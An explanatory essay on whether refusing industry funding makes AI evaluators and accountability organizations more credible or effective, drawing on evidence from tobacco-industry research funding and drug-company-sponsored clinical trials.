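# Does refusing industry funding make AI accountability organizations more credible or effective?

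## What industry funding is and how it could change an organization's work

Accountability organizations are bodies outside a company that test, audit or investigate what it does, or campaign about it. In artificial intelligence (AI) they include small nonprofits that test models for dangerous abilities, policy institutes that press for tighter rules, and consultancies that sell audits. Some refuse industry funding, meaning money from the companies whose products or conduct they judge. Others accept grants from those companies or charge them for the work. Supporters of refusal expect it to protect an organization's findings and reputation. But testing AI is expensive, and the companies hold much of what a tester needs to see, so an organization that avoids ties to them may have little money and little to examine.

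The question became practical in September 2026, when Dario Amodei committed Anthropic to hosting embedded evaluators in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). An evaluator is an organization that tests AI models or reviews a developer's safety claims, and an embedded one works inside the company with access close to an employee's. Sam Altman then made a similar promise for OpenAI, according to *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026). Anthropic and OpenAI are frontier AI companies, the few, including Google and Meta, that develop the most capable models. By 18 September, people were disputing which evaluators counted as independent. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reported attacks on METR over its staff's personal and professional ties. METR is an evaluator that takes no payment from frontier companies but depends on them for access.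 From 2028, an Illinois law will require large frontier developers to undergo an independent audit every year, according to *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026), so someone will have to decide whether an auditor that depends on the developer's fees counts as independent.

### Accuracy, credibility and influence

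People who recommend refusing industry money may mean that refusal makes findings more accurate, makes audiences more likely to believe them, or makes the organization more influential. Each of these can be true without the others.

Credibility is how far an audience believes a finding, which can differ from how far the finding deserves belief. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks paid credit rating agencies to grade the securities the banks were selling, and the agencies gave top grades to securities backed by risky mortgages. Investors knew the agencies as government-designated raters and relied on these inaccurate grades until the housing market collapsed. Conversely, an organization that takes no company money can publish a sound finding and be disbelieved because its staff used to work in the industry.

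An organization's work is effective if it changes what companies, governments or the public do, which is separate from whether it is accurate or trusted. A consultant paid by a company may get a fault fixed within a week without publishing anything about it, while a group that refused the company's money may describe the same fault correctly, convince every reader, and see nothing change. Claims about effectiveness, accuracy and trust therefore need different evidence. A survey of readers' trust, for example, doesn't show whether the findings were right.

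### The forms that support takes

Fees are the most direct form of industry funding. A company buys a particular piece of work, as Anthropic does from the consultancy Accenture, and can decline to buy again. A grant pays for a project or an organization's running costs, and the company usually has no finished product to accept or reject. RUSI, a London think tank, states in its report on outside access to AI models (2026) that Google's support made the project possible and that the views in the report are not necessarily Google's.

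In-kind support is help other than money, such as free use of AI models, data, office space or staff time. It is easy to overlook, and an organization that refuses all industry money can still accept it. Free model access can be worth a great deal to a group that would otherwise pay for every query.

Industry money can also come indirectly, from people or foundations whose wealth depends on the companies being evaluated. For example, an early investor in an AI company or an employee who owns shares in it may donate to an evaluator. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) describes a chain in which billionaires invest in AI companies and fund charities, and the charities set up organizations that present themselves as independent evaluators. No company in this chain decides who gets the money, and the donor may want nothing from the recipient. But a finding that lowers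 the company's value also lowers the donor's wealth, and Bak-Coleman doubts that passing the money through a charity removes the influence.

The terms of funding can matter as much as its source. A donor who supplies 2 per cent of a budget without conditions has much less leverage over the recipient than one who supplies 60 per cent and renews it yearly. A list of donors' names doesn't show that difference. The United Nations' scientific panel on AI named its funders as three governments and the Omidyar Network Fund, but *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence* (Tucker, Dignum and colleagues, 2026) criticizes the panel for not publishing the amounts, the conditions or the split between cash and in-kind support.

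### From the question to the conclusion

Funding can change an organization's output without anyone falsifying a result, starting with the choice of question. If a company commissions a test of whether its model can help someone make a pathogen, the report may be entirely accurate but won't show whether the same model harms teenagers who confide in it. Kalkar and colleagues write that frontier companies largely control what evaluators assess, who does the testing, who pays, what the public sees and how people interpret the results.

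Funding could also affect the design of a study. A tester who has two days and a restricted version of the model will find less than one who has a month and the full system, even if both are honest. Kalkar and colleagues cite reports of developers who limited evaluators' access to details of the model and demanded very short turnaround times. A company can also impose these limits on a tester it does not pay, but a tester who needs the fee will find it harder to turn down the work.

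Selective publication can mislead even when every study is good. Suppose a model has a serious fault that any competent evaluator has an even chance of finding, and a company hires five evaluators who work independently. The chance that all five find the fault is one in 32, so there is a 97 per cent chance that at least one misses it and writes a clean report. If the company controls publication and releases only a clean report, the public sees an honest study by a competent evaluator and draws the wrong conclusion. The remedy depends more on who has editorial control, the power to decide what a report says and whether it is published, than on who pays.

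An author has more freedom in wording a result than an outsider might expect. If a model shows no dangerous behaviour in 200 independent attempts, the author can truthfully write "We found no dangerous behaviour" or "the rate could still be as high as 1.5 per cent", which is roughly the upper limit at the usual 95 per cent confidence. An author who hopes for another contract has a reason to put the reassuring sentence in the summary and the other one in an appendix.

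The hope of repeat business can influence an evaluator even if the company asks for nothing. Kalkar and colleagues argue that when companies can shop around, evaluators have an incentive to be lenient to win repeat business. They cite the history of credit rating, which makes the argument plausible but does not measure the effect among AI evaluators. The pressure is worse for small assessors, and many are small enough to become financially dependent on the companies they assess, according to Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI*.

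Self-censorship is also hard to forbid. The AI Evaluator Forum, an association of evaluation groups, published an open letter on terms for embedded evaluators. Its *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) bans any payment that depends on the findings. A fixed fee satisfies that rule, but the evaluator may still believe that the next fee depends on the current report. The signatories seem to recognize this problem, because they also ask for funding mechanisms that let evaluators trust they will keep their funding after an unflattering report.

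### Selection and influence

A funder can shape what the public reads without changing an organization's work, by choosing recipients who already agree with it. Companies have ample opportunity to choose in this way. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026), safety claims about AI systems rest entirely on companies' own tests or on outside assessors the companies select.

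This makes cause hard to establish. Suppose two research groups test AI models. One thinks that present safeguards mostly work, and eight of its ten reports last year were favourable to the developers. The other is more suspicious, and three of its ten reports were favourable. A company then gives the first group a grant. The following year, each group again publishes ten reports, with eight favourable from the first and three from the second. The funded group's share of favourable reports is 50 percentage points higher, though the grant did not change any of them. Researchers call this kind of gap a funding effect, meaning a difference in results or conclusions between studies with different kinds of funder. The gap is real, but it is very weak evidence that money influences judgment until someone rules out selection.

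Comparing the same group before and after a grant would help, although the group may change its mind for other reasons in the meantime. Randomly assigning payers to evaluators would be much better, because payers could not then choose evaluators who were already friendly to them.

Organizations also choose whether to refuse industry money, and many that refuse it were probably critical of the industry already. If they publish harsher reports than organizations that accept the money, some of the difference may come from that existing attitude and some from companies' choices about whom to fund. The effect of the money itself would be only what remains.

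Selection can still do harm. With its grant, the trusting group can hire staff and publish twenty reports instead of ten, which shifts the balance of the literature even though each report is as good as before. The Irish Council for Civil Liberties raised a similar concern in a letter to the European Commission about appointments to the EU's scientific panel on AI. *The hazard of industry influence on the independent scientific panel* (2024) argues that AI providers have spent heavily on think tanks and academia to influence regulators indirectly. One organization's refusal doesn't solve that problem, because the company can fund another organization instead.

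Selection can also turn into influence. Banks that failed to get a top grade from one rating agency went to another that would give it. Once agencies expected to lose customers by being strict, even those that had started out with no sympathy for the banks had a reason to loosen their standards.

### Independence of money, access, staff and publication

A conflict of interest is a tie, financial or otherwise, that could bias someone's judgment, whether or not it does. An organization has financial independence when no company it judges could seriously hurt it by withholding support. It has independence of access when it can examine what matters without needing the company's goodwill. Even organizations that refuse all industry funding usually have little independence of access. Developers decide who gets access to their models and in what form, and researchers who probe the models risk losing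 it, according to earlier work cited in *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026). Developers can also give less access than they promised. OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors in November 2026. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomed the agreements but judged that they fell short of the employee-level access Altman had pledged.

Staff can have their own ties to a developer through past jobs, shares, spouses or hopes of future employment. The checklist in the AI Evaluator Forum's AEF-1 standard includes a question about whether evaluators work for the developer, or for a direct competitor, during the evaluation. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, points out that this question does not cover an evaluator who left the company last month or has a job offer from it. The journal PNAS, by comparison, counts competing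 interests from the previous 48 months. In Bak-Coleman's hypothetical example, an evaluator receives a lucrative job offer from the company during the evaluation and writes a favourable report, fearing that a critical one would lose them the job and any future invitation. A ban on company fees would not have prevented this. Charnock and colleagues also warn that evaluators embedded with a developer for a long time can gradually lose their independence, and suggest that colleagues who do not work on site periodically review the findings.

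Publication, the last of the four, can also be restricted when an organization takes no industry funding. METR takes no money from frontier companies, but when it examined how far AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, the company had the right to redact non-public information. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could still share its main conclusions and disclose the redactions, but readers cannot check most of the reasoning.

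Definitions of independence differ in what they cover. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) defines independent evaluators as those that hold no equity in the developer and do not depend on it financially or operationally. The European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models* similarly define independence as freedom from the provider's managerial, financial or operational influence. The AI Evaluator Forum letter covers access, retaliation and publication more fully but does not forbid an ordinary fee.

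Pooled funding is a middle course between refusing company money and taking it directly. Many payers contribute to a common fund and a third party distributes the money, so no company pays its own evaluator directly. Kalkar and colleagues propose a compulsory version for AI, in which an administrator free of company control would both choose and pay the evaluators. This would remove the financial reward for leniency and the company's power to pick a friendly evaluator, but it would not by itself give evaluators access inside the company. A separate fund also doesn't end dependence on a company that is its only funder. Meta's Oversight Board, which hears appeals against the platform's content decisions, is funded through an irrevocable trust that began with $130 million, but it still needs Meta to add money to the trust.

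### Four measures for comparing organizations

Readers can roughly compare AI organizations that refuse industry money with those that take it by looking at their budgets, the access they obtained, the unfavourable findings they published, and the changes that followed.

Budget means yearly spending and its sources, including in-kind support where anyone has put a value on it. It gives some idea of what refusing industry funding costs, though an organization that refuses it but has one rich foundation behind it may be better off than one that accepts several small industry contracts. Charnock and colleagues usefully divide access into infrastructure, personnel and documents, meaning whether evaluators could test the company's internal systems, question its staff and read its records. Access also includes the length of the visit.

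Unfavourable findings are those a company would rather not see published. Counting them is a crude measure of an evaluator's candour, because a count of zero may mean either that the evaluator was timid or that the product was sound, and an organization that runs fifty tests will find more faults than one that runs five. The count is more informative alongside the number of tests and a record of what the company redacted.

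Changes that follow a report can include a repaired fault, a delayed release or a new law. A company may have planned a repair before the report arrived, so the evidence that the report caused it is stronger when the company gives the report as its reason. Credibility is not among the four because researchers cannot measure it from an organization's own record. They need surveys of readers, or experiments in which people judge the same finding with different funders named.

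## Research paid for by tobacco companies

Critics of AI companies often compare them with the tobacco industry. Cigarette makers' funding of research on their own products is unusually well documented, because lawsuits in the 1990s forced the companies to release millions of internal papers. Much of the research concerned passive smoking, or breathing in smoke from other people's cigarettes. Epidemiologists linked passive smoking to lung cancer in 1981, and by 1986 the US Surgeon General had concluded that it caused disease.

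### Reviews of passive smoking

Some scientists kept publishing reviews that found no harm from passive smoking. In a 1998 paper in the medical journal JAMA, Deborah Barnes and Lisa Bero of the University of California examined what set those reviews apart. They searched Medline, Embase and a database of symposium proceedings, and found 106 reviews of the health effects of passive smoking published from 1980 to 1995. They scored each review for quality and recorded its conclusion, its year, the diseases it covered, whether it was peer reviewed, and whether its authors had ties to the tobacco industry.

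The BMJ's *Links to Tobacco Industry Influences Review Conclusions* (1998) reports that 39 of 106 reviews of passive smoking (37 per cent) concluded that it was not harmful. These included 29 of the 31 reviews by authors with tobacco industry ties (94 per cent) and 10 of the 75 by other authors (13 per cent).

Barnes and Bero then used a logistic regression, which estimates how strongly each factor is associated with a review's conclusion when the others are held constant. In the results, reprinted in Bero's *Tobacco industry manipulation of research*, industry ties had an odds ratio of 88.4 for denying harm (95 per cent confidence interval 16.4 to 476.5), and no other factor had a detectable association. The BMJ reported that authors with ties were 88 times more likely to deny harm, which mistakes a ratio of odds for a ratio of probabilities. The odds of denial were 29 to 2 for authors with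 ties and 10 to 65 for the rest, a ratio of about 94 before adjustment. In terms of probability, authors with ties were about seven times as likely to deny harm. The confidence interval is so wide partly because only two reviews by authors with ties did not deny harm.

The odds ratio barely moved once the model took quality into account. It should have fallen sharply if the industry's reviewers had denied harm only because their work was sloppy. The same reasoning counts against peer review, subject and date as explanations. But the odds ratio for quality had an interval from below 0.1 to 67.5, so Barnes and Bero could not tell whether better reviews tended to reach different conclusions. A quality score also covers only the items on its checklist, and an author can satisfy a checklist while giving too much weight to the wrong studies.

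The regression also could not separate influence from selection, but internal papers show that the industry used both. Notes from a 1988 meeting in London record a Philip Morris plan to recruit teams of scientists around the world "to keep the controversy alive", which is mostly selection. The Japanese Spousal Smoking Study is a clear case of influence. The industry wanted evidence that the 1981 research linking passive smoking to lung cancer had counted some smokers as non-smokers. A tobacco law firm managed the project, an industry scientist supervised it, and an industry consultant published the results in 1995 as sole author. One of the original Japanese investigators, who had kept the data, later reported that the consultant had left out data that did not support the industry's argument, and that the full data changed the conclusion. The published article acknowledged money from tobacco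 companies, but readers could not have known who had run the study.

A similar gap has appeared in research on e-cigarettes. *Big tobacco's dirty tricks* cites a 2019 meta-analysis of 94 publications in which 95.1 per cent of studies without financial conflicts of interest found potential harm, compared with 7.7 per cent of studies funded by the tobacco industry. This gap is harder to interpret because "potential harm" is an easy standard to meet, the two groups may have studied different questions, and the gap alone doesn't show which group was closer to the truth.

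### The Council for Tobacco Research

Tobacco companies also paid for a lot of sound research. In 1954, as evidence about lung cancer began to hurt sales, the largest US cigarette makers set up the Tobacco Industry Research Committee, which became the Council for Tobacco Research in 1964. According to *Activity of the Tobacco Industry in Research and Scientific Literature*, John Hill, the head of a public relations firm, had convinced the companies' chief executives that supporting science was better than shunning it. The Council promised to pay independent scientists to study tobacco and health, and well-respected researchers sat on its advisory board. By 1986 it had provided more than $130 million in funding and supported nearly 2,600 published papers.

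*The Grey Hoodie Project* (Abdalla and Abdalla, 2021) accepts those figures and agrees that much of the work was good. But most of the money went to research that had nothing to do with the health effects of tobacco. The people choosing the projects, often lawyers, rejected proposals that acknowledged that smoking was dangerous or nicotine addictive. They favoured the basic science of cancer and studies of other possible causes of lung disease, such as keeping birds as pets. A biologist who took a grant to study how tumours grow could do excellent work, and a reviewer would find no bias in the resulting paper, because the bias was in which studies the Council paid for.

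Between 1989 and 1993, a sister organization, the Center for Indoor Air Research, spent $11.2 million on projects reviewed by a scientific board and $4.0 million on projects reviewed by tobacco executives instead. Bero reports that 70 per cent of the board-reviewed projects examined indoor pollutants other than tobacco smoke, while almost two-thirds of the executive-reviewed projects concerned passive smoking. Three of the executive-reviewed projects supplied data for government hearings on indoor air and smoking. Bero suggests that the board-reviewed projects served to improve the industry's credibility and divert attention from tobacco smoke, which fits the figures well.

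Researchers have a reason to refuse industry money even if they are certain it won't affect their work, because by accepting a grant they lend the funder some of their reputation. At a 1990 liability trial in Mississippi, jurors saw a list of all the universities and medical schools the Council for Tobacco Research had supported. The list was useful to the industry because those institutions were respectable. But some of the grants advanced medicine, and scientists who turned them down would have had to find the money elsewhere or drop the work.

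### The Foundation for a Smoke-Free World

Legal settlements in the late 1990s closed the Council and the Center, and a federal court later banned US tobacco companies from recreating such bodies. The US litigation did not bind Philip Morris International (PMI), which launched the Foundation for a Smoke-Free World in September 2017. PMI pledged $80 million a year for 12 years to what it presented as an independent scientific organization devoted to ending smoking. PMI was introducing heated tobacco products at the time, and the foundation paid for research on such products.

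*Document analysis of the Foundation for a Smoke-Free World's scientific outputs* (Legg, Clift and Gilmore, 2023) compares two versions of the foundation's funding agreement with Philip Morris International (PMI). The 2018 version described the foundation as "free from influence" by PMI. In 2020 the parties changed this to "free from improper influence" and added that the foundation could exchange information with PMI to advance its purpose. Legg and colleagues take the change as a sign that PMI was exerting influence, though the wording shows only that the parties wanted to leave room for contact. The 2018 terms already benefited PMI by making the money conditional on research into "tobacco harm reduction", which includes moving smokers to other nicotine products, rather than broader tobacco control measures. Under those terms, a foundation could report every result honestly without studying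 the effect of cigarette taxes.

The World Health Organization (WHO) advised governments against working with the foundation as soon as it appeared. In January 2018 the deans of 17 schools of public health in the United States and Canada said they would not collaborate with it either, according to *Heated tobacco products*. A year later the foundation wrote to WHO's executive board to propose working together. *Where There's Smoke, There's Fire* counts 120 organizations and 182 individuals who urged WHO to refuse, and WHO's director-general refused. The foundation was rejected even though its president, Derek Yach, had a solid record as a critic of the industry and had co-written in 2001 that "academic naivete about tobacco companies' intentions is no longer excusable". *The WHO FCTC's lessons for addressing the commercial determinants of health* attributes the rejection entirely to the foundation's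 funding structure and its position as a proxy for the industry, not to any judgement on what it advocated.

Formal independence did not make the foundation credible to the public health bodies it most needed to convince. It helped more with other institutions. The University of California approved grants from the foundation, the *American Journal of Public Health* invited its staff to write a comment, and another charity took its money for a children's science competition. Legg and colleagues think these institutions would probably have turned down a tobacco company that approached them directly. That seems likely, though nobody has tested it.

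Their study of the foundation's output gives some support to the sceptics. They followed it for four years, gathered over 700 items, and checked them against a list of strategies that industries have used to influence science. They found most of the strategies, including all seven kinds of research listed as safe for industry. This evidence is weaker than it sounds because one of the seven is research on reducing harm rather than consumption, which any funder interested in harm reduction would support. They also did not examine a comparable foundation without tobacco money.

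The failures to disclose are more damaging. Several articles did not declare the foundation's funding when first published, and others named the foundation without mentioning PMI. One journal ran a special issue of nine papers, all by the foundation's staff or grantees, without declaring that both of its editors had financial links to the foundation. The publisher later attached an expression of concern to all nine.

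PMI ended the agreement in 2023 with a final payment of $140 million, and in May 2024 the foundation renamed itself Global Action to End Smoking. It now says that it does not seek or accept money from companies that make tobacco or non-medicinal nicotine products. Tobacco Tactics' *Global Action to End Smoking*, a profile by critics of the industry, points out that the foundation's bylaws would still allow it to accept such money. Most of the foundation's funding also comes from investments bought with PMI's payments, and it had $115.4 million in assets at the end of 2025. WHO's *Alert on Philip Morris-funded Foundation name change* (2024) repeated WHO's refusal to work with the foundation because it still operated with PMI's money. Refusing new payments hasn't repaired the foundation's reputation with WHO, but this is weak evidence about whether refusal can repair a reputation, because the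 foundation kept the earlier payments.

### How far the comparison with AI holds

Abdalla and Abdalla made the best-known case for comparing the technology industry with the tobacco industry. They argue that tobacco companies funded universities to improve their public image, gain a say in university decisions, steer research questions and find sympathetic academics, and that technology companies' money can serve the same purposes. They do not claim that technology companies intend this, since no lawsuit has opened those companies' files as lawsuits opened the tobacco companies' files.

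To see how many academics had ties to large technology companies, Abdalla and Abdalla looked up computer science professors at MIT, Stanford, Berkeley and the University of Toronto. Forty-nine had published at least one paper on the ethics of AI between January 2015 and April 2020. Of these, 19 had at some point taken a grant or award from a large technology company, 14 listed none, and 16 had published too little about their funding to classify. The 58 per cent that Abdalla and Abdalla report is 19 of the 33 with known funding. Depending on the other 16, the share among all 49 could be from 39 to 71 per cent. When Abdalla and Abdalla also counted graduate funding and past employment, 32 of the 33 professors they could classify had a tie. Among all the computer science professors with known funding, 52 per cent had taken company grants or awards, so the AI ethicists were not very unusual.

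Abdalla and Abdalla measured how common the ties were but did not check whether the 19 wrote more favourably about technology companies than the 14, so they have no equivalent of Barnes and Bero's odds ratio.

Research funding is also only one way for a company to gain influence. In *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026) list 27 mechanisms by which AI companies can influence regulation in their own interests, drawing partly on earlier work about tobacco, oil and drug companies. The list includes paying for research and education, lobbying, private meetings, political donations and jobs for former officials. They found 249 instances of these mechanisms in 100 news articles, but this count is less useful than the list because the two people who read each article often disagreed. Before discussing their disagreements, they had chosen exactly the same mechanisms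 for only 21 of the 100 articles, and had none in common for 35. The results also varied with the source of the articles. Lobbying appeared in 40 per cent of the 25 articles from the researchers' own collection, but in 3 per cent of the 75 they sampled from Reuters. Birhane and colleagues state that they did not try to measure how much capture occurs. If their list is roughly right, an accountability organization that refuses company money protects itself from one or two of the mechanisms, but companies can still use the rest.

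The comparison between tobacco and AI companies is weakest on concealment. Tobacco companies knew that smoking was dangerous and hid it, as *Seeking to be seen as legitimate members of the scientific community* recounts from their internal documents. Several AI companies publicly warn that their technology could be dangerous, and Amodei has called for pacing its development. This makes the direction of any bias harder to predict. Cigarette makers wanted findings that smoke was harmless, whereas an AI company might welcome a finding that its model is safe enough to sell, or one that makes the model look formidable. Public warnings do not remove the problem with the Council's grants, however, because a company could sincerely fund research on catastrophic risks and none on copyright.

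Researchers also have no agreed answer against which to check work on AI, so they cannot assume that a favourable report on an AI model is wrong. Barnes and Bero could treat a denial that passive smoking is harmful as a mistake because the evidence of harm was strong. Abdalla and Abdalla concede that the harms of AI are harder to demonstrate than deaths from smoking, and that most people think technology companies have done more good than harm.

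Access to what is being studied is the most important difference between the tobacco and AI industries when researchers consider refusing funding. Epidemiologists could study lung cancer in non-smokers without a tobacco company's permission, so those who refused the industry's money lost little else. Abdalla and Abdalla want to require financial independence of anyone who claims to study technology's effects on society, but they also describe critical work as nearly impossible unless companies open up their systems. They propose laws that would force companies to give unaffiliated academics access.

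## Drug trials and patient groups funded by drug companies

Medicine offers better evidence than tobacco on how company money affects findings. Companies, governments, universities and charities all pay for clinical trials, often of the same drugs, so researchers can compare thousands of similar studies that had different funders. Most of the trials are randomized, meaning chance decides which patients get which treatment. Researchers have less room to reach the answer they want in a randomized trial than in a review of other people's research.

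### Results and conclusions in company-sponsored studies

*Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (Lundh, Lexchin and colleagues, 2017) combined 75 papers that compared drug and device studies sponsored by manufacturers with studies that had other sponsors. It is still the current version of the review for Cochrane, an international organization that publishes systematic reviews of medical research. It reports its comparisons as risk ratios, which divide the probability of an outcome in one group by its probability in another. A risk ratio of 1.27 means that the outcome was 27 per cent more likely in the first group.

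| Outcome | Risk ratio, company-sponsored against other studies | 95% confidence interval | Papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Favourable results on efficacy | 1.27 | 1.17 to 1.37 | 25 |
| Favourable results on harms | 1.37 | 0.64 to 2.93 | 4 |
| Favourable overall conclusions | 1.34 | 1.19 to 1.51 | 29 |
| Agreement between results and conclusions | 0.83 | 0.70 to 0.98 | 6 |
| Satisfactory blinding | 1.25 | 1.05 to 1.50 | 13 |

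Lundh and colleagues found that company-sponsored studies were more likely than other studies to report that the product worked and to reach a conclusion in its favour. The sponsored studies' conclusions also matched their results less often. The four papers on harms don't establish whether sponsorship makes favourable findings more common, because the confidence interval runs from a third fewer such findings to almost three times as many. Lundh and colleagues rated the quality of the evidence as moderate for efficacy, low for conclusions and very low for harms.

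These gaps are far smaller than the sevenfold one in the passive smoking reviews, partly because of arithmetic. Few authors without tobacco ties denied harm, which left room for a large ratio. If half of all independent drug trials are favourable, the ratio cannot exceed two, even if every industry-funded trial is favourable. Another reason is that drug companies sell many products that work, whereas tobacco companies were defending a false claim.

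### Why quality checks do not explain the gap

Lundh and colleagues found no sign that company trials favoured sponsors because they were sloppy, which would be the simplest explanation. Company trials did about as well as others on most of the usual checks: assigning patients at random, concealing the assignments, following patients up and reporting the outcomes they had planned to report. They did better at blinding, which means keeping patients and doctors from knowing who got which drug. *Pharmaceutical industry sponsorship and research outcome and quality* (Lexchin, Bero and colleagues, 2003) had reached a similar result. Company-funded studies had about four times the odds of favouring the sponsor, but none of the 13 papers that examined methods found them to be of poorer quality.

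A company can get a favourable result from a trial that passes every check. It can compare its drug with a weak rival, or with too small a dose of a strong one. It can also measure many outcomes and emphasise the best ones in its report. A useless drug tested on ten unrelated outcomes has a 22 per cent chance of showing a statistically significant benefit on at least one. The company can also leave disappointing trials unpublished. Lexchin and colleagues mainly blame unsuitable comparison drugs and unpublished trials.

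Oostrom (2024), in *Funding of Clinical Trials and Reported Drug Efficacy*, separated some of these explanations by comparing trials that tested the same pair of drugs but had different funders. For example, Wyeth, which made the antidepressant Effexor, paid for 14 trials of it against Prozac, a competitor's drug. Effexor did better in 12 of those trials, and in one of the three trials of the same two drugs that had other funding.

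Oostrom examined 509 published trials of antidepressants and antipsychotics. A drug appeared 49 per cent more effective, relative to the other treatments in the trial, when its manufacturer or marketer had funded the trial or had ties to its authors. In trials of the antidepressant paroxetine that involved its manufacturer, 47 per cent of patients responded to the drug and 31 per cent to a placebo, a difference of 16 percentage points. In the other trials, 25 per cent responded to paroxetine and 23 per cent to a placebo, a difference of two points.

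Companies can fairly object to the simple comparisons because they spend their money on drugs they expect to work, so their trials should succeed more often. Oostrom's data support this, and also show that companies choose weaker drugs for comparison. These choices cannot explain the 49 per cent effect, which comes from trials of the same drugs against the same alternatives. Choosing the best outcome does not explain it either, because Oostrom used a standard measure of improvement throughout. Differences in dose, length, size and the patients enrolled accounted for only about 4 per cent of the effect, but that estimate is very imprecise and the data omit many features of trial design.

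Unpublished trials explain much more of the effect. Oostrom had results from 77 of them, and adding these to the analysis reduced the effect by 20 per cent. Many others were missing, as the data included results from only 23 per cent, or roughly one in four, of the 163 suitable antidepressant trials registered between 2006 and 2010. If each unpublished trial that Oostrom found stood for four like it, the effect would fall by about half. If three trials were missing for every one in the data, published or not, and the missing trials resembled the unpublished ones, it would fall by about 90 per cent. These calculations are rough and have large errors, but they suggest that selective publication accounts for much of the effect.

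### Favourable conclusions from unfavourable results

Authors can also help a company through the wording of a paper. *Financial ties and concordance between results and conclusions in meta-analyses* (Yank, Rennie and Bero, 2007) examined 124 meta-analyses of drugs for high blood pressure. A meta-analysis pools the data from several trials into one estimate. Yank and colleagues rated separately whether the pooled result favoured the drug and whether the meta-analysis's written conclusion did.

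Of the 49 meta-analyses with financial ties to a single drug company, 27 (55 per cent) had results favourable to the drug, but 45 (92 per cent) had favourable conclusions. At least 18 therefore had favourable conclusions without favourable results. In meta-analyses with non-profit funding, conclusions and results agreed closely. After adjustment for quality, ties to one company were associated with about five times the odds of a favourable conclusion (95 per cent confidence interval 1.54 to 16.92), but had no detectable association with favourable results.

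Yank and colleagues counted funding for the paper itself as a tie, along with company links that the first author had disclosed in other articles over the previous three years. For 12 of the 49 papers with ties, the disclosures in other articles were the only evidence, so someone reading one of those 12 would have seen no sign of the company.

The weak point of Yank and colleagues' study is its ratings. *How valid were the assessments of concordance between results and conclusions?* (2011), a letter from someone whose firm writes manuscripts for drug companies, objected that one person had rated most of the papers while knowing about their ties to drug companies. It gave the example of a paper whose conclusion was rated favourable to the study drug, apparently losartan, although the paper described losartan and three competitors as comparably effective. A second rater who did not know about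 the ties had checked 24 of the papers, and the two raters agreed only moderately on conclusions. Epstein (2007), in *Influence of pharmaceutical funding on the conclusions of meta-analyses*, acknowledged the unblinded rating but still thought the main findings likely to be robust. That seems right, because correcting one paper would lower the share of favourable conclusions only from 92 per cent to 90, and closing the 37-point gap would take many mistakes in the same direction.

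### Whether the money or the control matters

Later research casts some doubt on whether company funding by itself inflates a drug's measured benefit. In *Commercial funding and estimated intervention effects in randomized clinical trials* (2023), Nejstgaard, Laursen and colleagues combined eight studies covering 2,725 trials. These studies compared trials within the same meta-analysis, so the funders were less likely to be testing different things. They used a ratio of odds ratios, where a value below 1 means that commercially funded trials exaggerated the benefit. The overall ratio was 0.95, with an interval from 0.85 to 1.06, so there was no clear exaggeration.

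But that average combines two kinds of study. The ratio was 1.06 (0.95 to 1.17) in studies that recorded only whether a company had paid, and 0.88 (0.79 to 0.97), an exaggeration of about 12 per cent, in studies that recorded whether the funder was in a position to influence the trial. Nejstgaard and colleagues planned this comparison in advance but want others to confirm it. If the difference is confirmed, a company's control over the design, analysis and reporting of a trial biases the results more than its payment does.

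A larger project by Nejstgaard, Clayton and colleagues, *Association Between Commercial Funding and Estimated Intervention Effects in Randomized Trials*, assembled data on 4,936 trials and may change the picture. A preliminary analysis of about a fifth of them gave a ratio of 0.90 (0.84 to 0.96) for commercial funding, regardless of whether the funder had control. The effect may vary by field. Oostrom found it clearly for antidepressants, but there were too few antipsychotic trials to show it on their own. A 2023 study of cardiovascular trials, *Inadequate Reporting of Cointerventions, Other Methodological Factors, and Treatment Estimates*, found no association between industry involvement and the size of the benefit, though only 12 per cent of its trials lacked industry funding.

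*Is there a funding bias in biomedical research?* (Roig-Loscertales, 2026) argues that nobody has identified a clear mechanism or produced compelling evidence of a systematic error in companies' favour. The objection has some force against the raw gap in favourable results between company-funded and other trials, since that gap reflects both companies' influence and their choice of promising drugs. It is weaker against Oostrom's comparison of identical drugs, and leaving trials with unfavourable results unpublished is a clear enough mechanism.

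Refusing company money would also mean losing a lot of research. Oostrom cites an estimate that industry pays for 70 per cent of clinical trials. *SPIRIT 2025 explanation and elaboration*, a guideline on trial protocols, cites a study that put the median cost of a late-stage industry trial at $21.4 million (£16.9 million). Trials funded by the UK's National Institute for Health and Care Research cost about £1.3 million on average. Only 54 of Oostrom's 509 trials had no tie to the maker of any drug they tested. If the rest had needed public money, many would probably not have happened, and doctors would have had to prescribe those drugs with less evidence.

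### Trial registration

Medical journals tried to stop drug companies from hiding trials without barring them from funding research. The International Committee of Medical Journal Editors adopted a policy that its member journals would publish a trial that began after 1 July 2005 only if the researchers had listed it in a public registry before enrolling patients. Registration makes it harder to hide a trial. The registry entry can also state the main outcome in advance, so that readers can see if the published paper features a different one.

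Joel Lexchin, one of the Cochrane reviewers, told the medical journal CMAJ after an earlier edition of the review that the previous decade's changes "haven't made any difference". But in Oostrom's data, which cover a longer period, the effect of sponsorship was significantly smaller after 2005 than before. It was also smaller in registered trials than in unregistered ones, though that evidence is weaker, partly because only 12 per cent of the sample was registered.

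*Preregistration and Credibility of Clinical Trials* (Decker and Ottaviani, 2023) also points to a problem in trials that were not registered in advance. It examined trials that companies and others had run before a drug's approval and reported to the main US registry. Among those not registered in advance, the number of results jumped at the 5 per cent threshold for statistical significance. Chance would not produce such a jump, which suggests that some researchers had adjusted their analysis or reporting until the result counted as significant.

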